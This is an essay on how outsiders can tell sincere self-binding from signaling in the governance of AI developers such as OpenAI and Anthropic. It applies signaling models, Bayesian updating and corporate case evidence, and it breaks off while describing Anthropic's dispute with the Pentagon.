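# Tests for Telling Sincere Self-Binding from Signaling in the Governance of AI Developers, 2015 to 2026

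## Why the same corporate structure has two explanations

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have placed legal limits on themselves that are rare elsewhere in business, such as control by a charity or a board that investors do not elect. A company may adopt such a limit because it expects to be tempted later and wants to restrain itself, or because the limit appeals to investors, recruits, customers and lawmakers. These motives are hard to tell apart when the limit is announced, as with the cap OpenAI put on its investors' returns in March 2019.

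OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its leaders later concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, far more than they thought donors would give. They set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investment and offer employees a financial stake. Under the terms that OpenAI (2019) published, first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated the same day that an investor with $10 million in the company would reach the cap only after $1 billion in returns.

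Founders who feared their own future temptations could well have written those terms. OpenAI's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of work, and its leaders expected success to create vastly more value than OpenAI would owe to investors and staff. It makes sense to decide who gets such a surplus before anyone has to give it up. Other provisions also fit this explanation. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts. Investors and employees had to agree in writing that the mission came before their own returns.

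Founders who mainly wanted to look trustworthy could have written the same terms. They would have wanted a ceiling they could mention to reporters and job applicants, but one high enough that no investor would walk away. OpenAI's announcement did end by inviting readers to apply for a job. TechCrunch thought a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved many of the same goals, and could see why some people found the structure "limited" in name only. Such founders would also have kept some freedom to change course, and OpenAI did warn that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

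Nearly every one of these details also fits the opposite explanation. OpenAI justified the high multiple by the risk its first investors were taking, and a lower one might have left the mission without money. The voting rule that would restrain a greedy director would also reassure a sceptical journalist. OpenAI gave both purposes in a single sentence, writing that it wanted to raise more capital "while still serving our mission". Readers cannot tell from that sentence which purpose came first.

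### Four terms

A constraint is a rule that forbids or requires something a person or company would otherwise be free to decide. A monthly spending limit on a bank card is one.

Self-binding means adopting a rule now that makes it harder to act differently later, because one expects to be tempted. A guest who hands his car keys to a friend at the start of a party binds himself, because he expects his judgement to be worse by midnight.

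An empty signal is a constraint that someone adopts to make an impression, with no intention of keeping it. An example is an hourly cleaning sheet on a café's washroom door that one employee initials eight times at closing.

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is true. Any job applicant can claim to be hard-working, so an employer learns little from the claim, even when it is true.

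Self-binding and empty signals differ in intention, which outsiders cannot observe. Self-binding can also work as a signal, as when a party guest gives up his car keys to keep himself from driving drunk and impresses his friends by doing so. Intention also doesn't determine the effect. A sincere rule may fail because a lawyer drafted it badly, and a cleaning checklist that a café posts only for show may start to bind the owner once customers complain about the blank boxes.

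### The legal forms

AI developers have built their constraints mostly out of five devices, which they often combine.

The oldest such corporate structure in this field is nonprofit control. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose, but it can govern a company that has investors by choosing that company's directors or managers. Before October 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI's nonprofit owned a small management company that controlled the capped-profit business.

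A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a PBC whose stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic has pointed out that this form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

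Special share classes separate rights that an ordinary share combines, mainly a claim on profits and a vote. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, a company owned by its seven co-founders held a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote, and a trust held a single Class T share that elects four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Neither share carries any claim on profits (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). OpenAI's nonprofit also governs through a special class, called Class N in the company's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025).

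An ordinary trust holds property for the benefit of particular people, whereas a purpose trust holds it to advance an aim. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds Anthropic's Class T share, is a purpose trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and its legal purpose is the same as the company's. Its power over the board grew in stages, under terms that also allow amendment.

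In a published safety policy, a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if its models reach particular capabilities. Anthropic's version is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Unlike the other four devices, such a policy governs what the company does with its models and does not change ownership or voting.

The table below lists the structural constraints of six developers but not their safety policies. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and its entry begins with Google's purchase of the start-up DeepMind. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, launched xAI as a rival in 2023, and it has since become part of his rocket company SpaceX. Inflection is the start-up that made the chatbot Pi, and Meta owns Facebook.

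| Developer | Constraint | Year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit status | 2015 |
| OpenAI | Capped-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control | 2019 |
| OpenAI | PBC under the nonprofit's control, in place of the capped-profit company | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Independent ethics board, as a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google | 2014 |
| Anthropic | PBC status | 2021 |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2021 (first version), 2023 (Class T share) |
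| xAI | Benefit-corporation status | 2023 |
| Inflection | PBC status | 2022 |
| Meta | None of these forms; an ordinary for-profit corporation | n/a |

The OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the DeepMind condition comes from an essay by the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When OpenAI (2025) announced that it would give up the profit cap and become a PBC, its chief executive, Sam Altman, named xAI as another laboratory with that form. Altman was describing a competitor, and his statement does not establish xAI's legal status at the time.

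### Why stated motives settle little

Evidence of the founders' intentions may not settle the matter. OpenAI has left an unusual amount of it, because Musk's lawsuit made years of private correspondence public. The correspondence shows both motives, sometimes on the same page.

In May 2015, Altman proposed to Musk a laboratory whose technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" and whose staff would be paid like those of a start-up (*OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*). That November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. This looks like self-binding, since it was planned in private before the laboratory was announced. Three weeks later, while editing the launch announcement, Musk told Altman that "the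 whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his own draft, Musk conceded that the pay was low and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most to the best researchers. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the laboratory's leading scientist, wrote that sharing all its research was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes" and that it would make sense to become less open later. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) later published that exchange but cut the phrase about recruitment from the quotation in its main text.

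These emails are better evidence than a press release, but a private promise can also be a signal. Altman was describing his safety rule to a man whose money he wanted and who was openly afraid of AI.

Notes of a phone call in September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company, record both motives. Musk said that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". Sutskever worried that an ordinary corporation would not be answerable to the mission and preferred "a new entity beholden to the mission", which Musk agreed sounded better. Musk may have cared about the substance as well as the appearance, and OpenAI released the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to damage his case. The call shows that a group can settle on one structure for different reasons, so a company may not have a single motive.

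Even private notes may not show whether a commitment was sincere. In November 2017, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, since "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (The founders used "B-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a social mission.) Musk's lawyers took this as an admission of deceit, and they could point to a September email in which Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit. OpenAI's interpretation is that Musk had demanded a commitment and Brockman declined to make one he might break. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that the notes were open to several interpretations, one of which would support a claim of fraud, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon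 Musk’s best evidence* (2026). She sent the case to trial in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended after two weeks of testimony without a ruling on whether the founders had meant what they promised. In May 2026 the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

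Public statements of motive carry even less weight. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He may be sincere, but an insincere executive could have said the same thing just as easily. Anthropic's filing justified the Class F share to investors by calling the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*), but founders who simply liked being in charge would probably have given much the same reason.

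Regulators and critics have also interpreted the same structure differently. In October 2025 the Delaware Attorney General's office (2025) announced that it had secured OpenAI's commitment to leave its nonprofit in control of the new PBC, with the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called that control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business. The two sides largely agreed about who held the power on paper, but Weissman objected to how it was used.

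Tallarita's essay helps explain why a company's governing documents can never fully settle whether its founders are sincere. No contract can specify whom to hire as chief executive, when to dismiss her, or how to balance safety against revenue in an unforeseen situation, and a company that tried to fix all this in advance could not compete. Any workable constraint therefore leaves the board considerable discretion, and the result depends on its members' character and incentives. "Character, however, is hardly legible from the outside," he writes. His remedy is to give outsiders the power and the incentive to enforce the promise, so that it holds even if the founders leave or change their minds. Because sincere founders also need some flexibility, finding it in a constraint is weak evidence of bad faith.

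### Four tests of conduct

What a company does under a constraint is easier to observe than what its founders felt when they adopted it, and four tests help distinguish sincere self-binding from signaling. The first is whether the constraint ever produced a binding event, an occasion when it forced the company to decide differently than it otherwise would have. The second is whether the company removed, weakened, reinterpreted or circumvented the constraint, especially just when it began to bind. The third is who holds the legal power to change or remove the constraint, and whose consent they need. The fourth is whether the way the company advertised the constraint to investors, recruits, customers and lawmakers matched what it actually required.

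## What each explanation predicts and how much a piece of evidence can count

The four tests are useful only where a sincere company and an insincere one would behave differently. Economists' standard model for working out when that happens began with hiring. Employers cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that education can sort applicants by productivity even if it teaches them nothing useful.

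In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, counting effort as well as money, and costs the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Suppose the requirement is 1.5 units. A less productive worker who got the education would keep only 0.5 (a wage of 2 minus a cost of 1.5), so he is better off skipping it and earning 1. A more productive worker would keep 1.25, so he gets the education. These choices confirm the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups in this way. Below 1, the less productive workers would get the education too, and above 2, nobody would.

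### When a constraint tells companies apart

The same reasoning works for companies. Let B be the benefit a company gets from an audience for adopting a constraint, such as cheaper capital or better recruits. Let c1 be what a sincere company loses by keeping the constraint, and c2 what an insincere one loses. Each company adopts the constraint if B is larger than its loss. Usually c1 is smaller than c2, since a sincere company mostly gives up things it did not want to do anyway. Adopting the constraint distinguishes the two companies only if B lies between c1 and c2.

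Suppose a developer promises not to release any product until an outside body approves it, and investors and recruits reward the promise with advantages worth $100 million. A sincere developer would have held back most of the risky products anyway, so the delays cost it only $40 million. An insincere developer, which wanted to release them quickly, would lose $150 million from the delays. The sincere developer adopts the rule for a net gain of $60 million, while the insincere one declines because it would have a net loss of $50 million. Anyone who sees the rule can infer that the company is sincere.

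Now suppose the outside body can only give advice. Keeping the rule costs the sincere developer $10 million and the insincere one $30 million, so both adopt it and the audience cannot tell them apart. Even if investors notice this and halve the reward to $50 million, both developers still gain from the rule. Spence described the equivalent in hiring, a job requirement that every applicant meets, so the employer learns nothing from it. Applicants still meet it because the employer would take failure to do so as a bad sign.

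A constraint can also be too expensive. If it costs even the sincere developer more than $100 million, neither company adopts it, so its absence is not a sign of insincerity. Spence gave the example of education available only in amounts of one or three units. One unit costs too little to distinguish anybody, and three cost the better workers more than they gain. Corporate law also offers a limited choice of forms, so a sincere founder may have to choose between a symbolic commitment and a restriction that would ruin the company.

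So a constraint can be both a signal and sincere. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), give the example of car warranties. A manufacturer offers a ten-year warranty to sell cars, but it can afford the offer only if the cars are good, since the maker of bad cars would spend the decade paying for repairs. The warranty is a sales device, but it is also honest. Spence wrote that a person who gets an education "need not think of himself as signaling." The emails in which OpenAI's founders connected their structure with recruitment are therefore weak evidence that they were insincere. The useful contrast is between a constraint meant to hold and an empty signal.

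The size of a sacrifice can mislead too, because its value as evidence depends on how the cost compares with the reward that an insincere company could expect. In Spence's example, an education requirement of 1.9 units sorts workers no better than one of 1.1 units and only makes the productive ones spend more. A developer that gives up $50 million and attracts $1 billion of investment by doing so has given little evidence of sincerity, perhaps less than one that gives up $5 million in a way nobody was likely to notice.

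An insincere company also pays c2 only if it keeps following the rule. The developer in the earlier example would lose $150 million under the outside body's veto. If its managers think they have an 80% chance of repealing the rule before it costs them anything, their expected cost is 20% of $150 million, or $30 million. That is less than the $100 million reward, so they adopt the rule. A constraint that would have separated sincere companies from insincere ones can therefore fail to do so if it is easy to remove. This is why who holds the amendment rights (the legal power to change or remove a constraint) affects how much all the other evidence can count.

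Spence's model fits AI development badly in two ways. He limited it to signalers who are numerous and who appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas AI developers are few and raise money repeatedly, so a reputation may restrain them where a single transaction would not. His employer also learns from experience which signals to trust, but investors in AI developers have only a handful of unusual structures to learn from.

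The example above also assumed that both kinds of company receive the same benefit. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, question this assumption in a different setting, where the United States tries to reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state gains more from reassuring its rivals than a restrained one does, because it can wait quietly until it is strong enough to attack. The same may be true of companies. If trust is worth $200 million to an insincere developer because it plans to exploit that trust later, a cost of $150 million will not deter it.

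### Sunk costs, tied hands and hostages

Scholars of international relations have a similar problem with threats and promises between states, since a bluffing leader sounds much like a sincere one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make themselves believable. A leader sinks costs by spending something at the start, as when he mobilises troops. He ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he fails to follow through, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning. A company sinks costs when it makes a gift it cannot take back, and it ties its hands when it signs a contract that will cost it money if it breaks a promise.

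These methods have different effects on an insincere person, as Slantchev shows with a crisis between two countries. Suppose winning is worth 10 to the challenger, leaving things alone is worth 0, and mobilising costs a resolute challenger 5 and an irresolute one 11. The irresolute challenger would lose 1 even if his opponent gave way at once, so he never mobilises, and mobilisation proves resolve. If mobilising costs him only 7, he could gain 3, and he will sometimes bluff. Paying either cost would not make him more willing to fight, so once he had mobilised he would still rather back down.

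Tied hands can make an irresolute actor prefer to follow through. In Slantchev's example, the irresolute challenger values backing down at −10 and war at −12, so he backs down. If a public promise adds a penalty of 6 for retreat, backing down falls to −16 and he prefers to fight. By the same logic, an insincere company will keep its promise if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. A sunk cost is mainly evidence of what a company's leaders want, whereas tied hands also affect what they will do.

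Real constraints often both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and makes war more attractive by improving the chance of winning. Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model, but bluffing became possible when Slantchev allowed one act to have both effects. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs, which a sender will have to pay in future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which a sender pays at once but can recover by keeping the promise. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a sender more credible even when they were low, while sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs did so only when they were high.

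CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied all four mechanisms to AI. It counts public commitments to test models as tied hands and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. It also warns that audiences can misread signals and that some signals are unintentional.

The idea of tied hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is his limit. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He no longer has to bluff, because at any price above $16,000 he would also lose the $5,000. Schelling also saw that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The buyer can guard against this by making bets with many people, since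 it would be expensive to negotiate with all of them. A corporate constraint has the same weakness as the single bet if one friendly trustee or shareholder can waive it.

Schelling's buyer binds himself to get a better price, not to resist temptation. A founder can likewise adopt a real and effective constraint for selfish reasons, which matters for the rival explanations below.

Business partners use a related device. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observed that credible commitments mostly involve irreversible, specialised investments, and that companies make them to support trade with each other. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, surveyed research on "hostages", things of value that people stand to lose if they abuse someone's trust. An employee who buys a house near a new job gives the employer a hostage, because leaving early would mean moving again. The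 hostage restrains him only if it is worth more to him than what he would gain by leaving. Separately, buying the house may signal to the employer that he does not expect a better offer.

Raub's condition implies that a constraint on a fast-growing company can fail without any change to its wording, because the gain from breaking it can outgrow the penalty. A $50 million penalty will stop a company from breaking a promise when the breach would bring in $30 million, but not when it would bring in $300 million. Patell and Guest call the equivalent problem between states the "power shift" problem. Costs that look large today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer.

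### Predictions on the four tests

The table below shows how a company would probably behave under each explanation. The last column lists evidence that is common under both and therefore does little to distinguish them.

| Test | If the company meant to bind itself | If the constraint was an empty signal | What fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The company gives up money, speed or a deal because of the rule, sometimes when no outsider is watching | The company follows the rule while that is cheap and finds an exception when it becomes expensive | No occasion to apply the rule has arisen |
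| Loosening | Changes are rare, the company explains them openly, and their timing has little to do with money | Changes come just as the rule begins to bind, and they favor the company | One revision weakens some terms and strengthens others |
| Amendment rights | People who do not profit from a change must consent to it | Those who would profit can change the rule on their own, perhaps without telling anyone | An ordinary supermajority clause |
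| Marketing | The company describes the rule accurately, exceptions included, to every audience | Claims to the public go further than the legal terms, and investors hear a different account | Heavy advertising of a rule the company describes accurately |

An outsider with access to the documents can check amendment rights and marketing on the day a company announces its constraint. They can't use the tests of cost and loosening until the constraint conflicts with something the company wants to do, which may take years. Those tests then give stronger evidence, because they show what people did when money was at stake.

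A comparison company (a developer without the constraint) can help with the cost test. If a constrained developer delays a product for six months and an unconstrained competitor delays a similar one for just as long, the constraint probably made no difference. The comparison can also reveal where a rule has bound a company without producing any visible event. For example, staff may never propose a project they know the rule forbids, and investors who want more than a capped return may never approach the company.

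### Three rival explanations

There are three possible explanations for a constraint besides sincere self-binding and empty signaling, and each can produce a record that looks like one of those two.

A regulator may have demanded the constraint. The commitments that OpenAI gave Delaware's Attorney General in 2025 may be an example. This explanation predicts that the constraint appears when an official has leverage over the company, and that the company accepts costs under it while the official can still enforce it. The company may therefore pass the cost test for years even if its leaders don't care about the rule. Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether the company does more than the regulator required, or whether other companies under the same legal pressure accept the same terms.

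The constraint may bind investors and entrench the founders. Founders who dislike outside interference have good reason to give themselves special votes and describe the arrangement as protection for the mission. The co-founders' Class F share at Anthropic raises this question. This explanation predicts that the rule burdens investors but hardly ever burdens the founders, and that the founders defend it stubbornly. They would pass the test on loosening more easily than many sincere companies, because they like the rule. An observer therefore has to check who bore each burden. Entrenchment becomes less plausible if the founders once accepted a limit on their own power or wealth.

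The company may also have meant what it said and later decided that the rule was a mistake. Its leaders would then give reasons that made sense apart from the money, sometimes drop rules whose removal brought no profit, and probably replace the old rule with something else. This explanation is hard to separate from an empty signal because a rule's faults often show up the first time it binds. A safety threshold may look sensible until a model reaches it and the engineers find that nobody can measure it, so suspicious timing can be partly innocent. But people more easily believe that a rule is mistaken when it is costing them money, and the leaders themselves may not know whether the rule's faults or its cost moved them.

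### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' theorem can combine different kinds of evidence. An evaluator starts with the odds that the constraint was sincere, estimated before looking at the company's conduct. For each new piece of evidence, the evaluator updates the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the constraint were sincere divided by its probability if the constraint were an empty signal. Spence similarly described employers as revising their beliefs about applicants with each round of hiring.

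The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has observed enough constrained AI developers to measure them. Suppose an observer starts at odds of 1 to 1, or 50%, that a company's constraint was sincere. The company then accepts a real loss to follow its rule. The observer thinks 60% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would have done the same in that situation, a ratio of 2, so the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%.

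Later the company loosens the rule. The observer thinks 20% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would have done so in those circumstances, a ratio of 1/3. Multiplying the earlier odds of 2 to 1 by 1/3 gives odds of 2 to 3, or a 40% probability of sincerity, slightly below where the observer began.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the observer thinks sincere companies change their minds more often, and raises the 20% to 30%, the ratio for loosening becomes 1/2 and the probability ends at 50%. With the original ratios, someone who began with an 80% belief in the company's sincerity would end at 73%, and someone who began at 20% would end at 14%. Those two people weigh every piece of evidence the same way, and writing down the numbers at least shows them that they disagree only about the starting probability.

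Slantchev's crisis example shows how to derive a likelihood ratio from a model. Mobilising costs a resolute challenger 5 and an irresolute one 7, and the opponent initially thinks the two types equally likely. The resolute challenger always mobilises, and the irresolute one does so a quarter of the time. If he bluffed more often, the opponent would always resist, and if he bluffed less often, the opponent would always give way, which would make bluffing profitable. Mobilisation is therefore an imperfect signal, but it is four times as probable from a resolute challenger and raises the opponent's belief that the challenger is resolute from 50% to 80%.

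Keeping a rule that never constrained the company is almost no evidence of sincerity. Suppose a company has kept its rule for five years, and in that time the rule has never forbidden anything the company wanted to do. A sincere company would almost certainly have kept it, say with a probability of 95%. An insincere company would probably have kept it too, since doing so required no sacrifice, but it might have dropped the rule early to be safe. If its probability of keeping the rule is 85%, the likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 85, or about 1.1, and an observer who began at 50% confidence in the company's sincerity moves to 53%. Another five such years would add little more, so a long record of compliance can be weaker evidence than a single week in which the rule was hard to keep.

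Observers can also go wrong by multiplying the ratios for related pieces of evidence without adjusting each one for the evidence already counted. Suppose a company weakens its safety rule, but its website still describes the old version. An observer might assign a ratio of 1/3 to the weakening and 1/2 to the outdated website, and multiply them to get 1/6. From even odds, this gives a 14% probability that the company was sincere. But the website became inaccurate because the rule changed. If companies that weaken a rule are equally slow to correct their websites whether or not they were sincere, the outdated website adds no evidence once the weakening is counted, and the probability should be 25%.

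How much an accepted cost counts as evidence also depends on how easily the company can amend the rule. A company that can drop a rule whenever it likes risks little by accepting a cost this year, since it can avoid a larger one next year. An accepted cost may deserve a ratio of 2 if the rule is hard to repeal, and closer to 1 if the founders could end it with a single vote.

Considering more explanations can change how much a piece of evidence supports sincerity, because the explanations share the total probability. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to sincere self-binding, an empty signal and founder entrenchment, and then learns that the company turned down a lucrative deal under its rule, at its investors' expense. The probability of this refusal is 60% if the rule was sincere, 30% if it was an empty signal and, say, 90% if the founders wanted to keep investors weak. Dividing each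 figure by their total of 180 gives 33%, 17% and 50%. The refusal halves the probability of an empty signal but leaves the probability of sincerity at 33%. An observer who had considered only sincerity and an empty signal, with equal weight on each, would have raised the probability of sincerity from 50% to 67%.

### Does a company have an intention at all?

All this assumes that a company has a single set of aims, but founders, directors and investors may want different things, as OpenAI's founders did in 2017. People also leave. Patell and Guest raise this difficulty for states and call it the "type shift" problem. The usual models of signaling assume that the sender's character stays fixed, but governments and the aims of the people in them change, so a signal can be sincere when a state sends it and unreliable ten years later.

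One reply is to ask what the people who can change the rule at a given time intend, rather than what the company "really" intends. Whose intentions count then depends on the amendment rights. Suppose that three of a company's seven directors would accept large losses to keep a safety rule and the other four would not. If a simple majority can repeal the rule, the three do not matter much. If repeal needs six votes, the three can protect the rule, and outsiders can rely on the company more than the views of most of its directors would suggest.

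A judgement about sincerity needs a date, because a constraint may be sincere in one year and empty in a later one. Evidence from after a change of leadership also reveals less about the founders' sincerity. If new managers repeal a rule that the founders wrote, the repeal is almost as likely whether or not the founders were sincere, so its likelihood ratio moves towards 1. The repeal is still evidence that the founders failed to protect the rule from their successors.

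### Should intention matter?

A more radical objection is that observers should ignore sincerity and look only at what a rule does. In *AI Safety Rhetoric*, a short online note on AI companies' public language, Kim (2026) recommends treating intention as "a black box". On this view, the important questions are whether a company's statements later became rules that constrained it, and whether outsiders can assign responsibility when something goes wrong. Kim thinks the same language can serve as self-binding or as a shield against blame, and that observers cannot tell which from its tone.

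Older work strengthens this objection. Schelling wrote that an observer can rarely tell whether someone is using a commitment deliberately, by instinct or by accident. In Slantchev's model, even an irresolute challenger fights once the penalty for retreat is large enough, so an opponent who knows about the penalty doesn't need to know whether the challenger is resolute. A lawmaker deciding whether to rely on a company's promise might reasonably examine the penalty for breaking it and ignore the founders' motives.

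The objection holds for rules with complete terms and large penalties. But most corporate constraints leave the board the discretion that Tallarita described, and penalties can become too small as a company grows. In both cases, the outcome depends partly on what the people in charge want.

Effects are also visible only after the event. A person deciding whether to work for a developer or invest in it often has to judge a rule that has never applied to anything. She needs to forecast how the company will act when the rule conflicts with its interests, and a belief about its leaders' intentions is largely such a forecast. Asking whether they were sincere then means asking whether they would keep the rule in that situation, so their past conduct is relevant evidence even if nobody can ever know what they privately felt.

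## Did the constraint ever cost the company anything?

The cost test has five steps for finding an occasion when keeping a rule hurt the company that adopted it. A bakery that promises to sell its cream cakes only on the day it makes them can illustrate each step.

1. Find a binding event. The bakery has one when it closes with twenty cakes unsold. On evenings when it sells out, the promise forbids nothing.
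2. Estimate what the company would otherwise have done and earned. Without the promise, the owner would have sold the twenty cakes the next morning at half price, for $200.
3. Ask whether the people who could have avoided the loss accepted it knowingly. The owner did if she threw the cakes away herself, but not if an assistant binned them by mistake.
4. Subtract any gain in reputation. If a photograph of the full bin brings in new customers worth $150, the promise has cost her $50.
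5. Check that the promise caused the choice. A food-safety law may have required her to throw the cakes away, the fridge may have failed overnight, or she may dislike stale cake so much that she would have binned them anyway.

When an AI developer makes a sacrifice, the cause may be a legal order, a security failure or the chief executive's own preference rather than the constraint. If the chief executive would have made the sacrifice without any constraint, it is good evidence that she cares about the aim, but it doesn't show that the constraint would restrain a successor who cared less.

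### A model from share buybacks

Two management researchers have compared what hundreds of companies promised in their share buyback programs with what they did. In such a program, a board authorises the company to buy a stated number of its own shares, which returns cash to investors. In the late 1980s American investors were pressing managers to show that they were not wasting the company's money. Many companies responded by announcing a buyback program, and their share prices usually rose when they did. But the programs set no dates, so a company could announce one and buy nothing.

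*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. Between September 1986 and December 1990, those companies adopted 544 stock repurchase programs. In each year after announcing a program, they bought an average of 9% of the shares available under it. A company buying at that rate would complete less than half of its program in five years.

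Westphal and Zajac also measured the chief executive's power over the board, using an index of four facts: how long she had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after her, whether she also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less stock, but the effect was small. A one-point rise in the index (about one standard deviation) went with a fall of roughly 0.4 percentage points from an average of 9%. Companies also bought back less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had announced programs without carrying them out. Westphal and Zajac concluded that managers were learning from each other that an announcement could be enough.

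*Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined long-term incentive plans, which are meant to tie executives' pay to results, at more than 400 companies over ten years. Shareholders reacted well even to plans that companies adopted only symbolically, and such plans also headed off reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control. Of these plans, 54% led to no grants. An earlier paper, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994), found that early adopters were more likely to want the plans for their substance, while later adopters were more likely to want respectability. If AI developers follow the same pattern, a company that copies a rival's structure after it has become fashionable deserves more suspicion than the company that invented it.

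The method only partly applies to AI. A buyback program specifies a number of shares, so anyone can calculate how much of it the company has carried out. A trust or a safety policy has no such total. The researchers also had a large sample. They conceded that a company might abandon a buyback for innocent reasons, such as a lawsuit or a price war, but argued that across hundreds of companies these accidents would not be correlated with the chief executive's power. With half a dozen AI developers, accidents do not average out, so each case has to go through the steps separately.

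### The chatbot Anthropic held back in 2022

Anthropic made its best-known sacrifice before most of its constraints existed. According to *Core Views on AI Safety*, which it published in March 2023, the company had the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and won the first mass audience for a chatbot. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when, by its own account, the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

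The size of the loss depends on what one thinks would have happened otherwise. Anthropic might have taken the position that OpenAI took, or it might have attracted little notice, since it was a young company with limited computing power and no consumer business. Even OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview". Anthropic's leaders therefore knowingly gave up a commercial lead of uncertain value, and the much larger value it appears to have had in hindsight shouldn't count as evidence of their intentions.

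Anthropic's decision to hold the model back is still better evidence than most, because the company did not publicize it at the time. But it disclosed the decision in the same month that it began selling Claude, when a reputation for restraint was useful.

No rule required Anthropic to delay its release in 2022, so the delay doesn't show a constraint binding the company. The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's Class T share both date from 2023, and public benefit corporation status only obliges directors to balance interests. The delay does suggest that Anthropic's founders cared about safety in 2022, and an observer could reasonably start with higher odds that they were sincere. But it can't show whether the constraints they adopted later would hold.

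### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's limits on military use have been tested much harder. Anthropic says that it has supported the US military since June 2024 and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks over the terms of use broke down that winter. The department wanted access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

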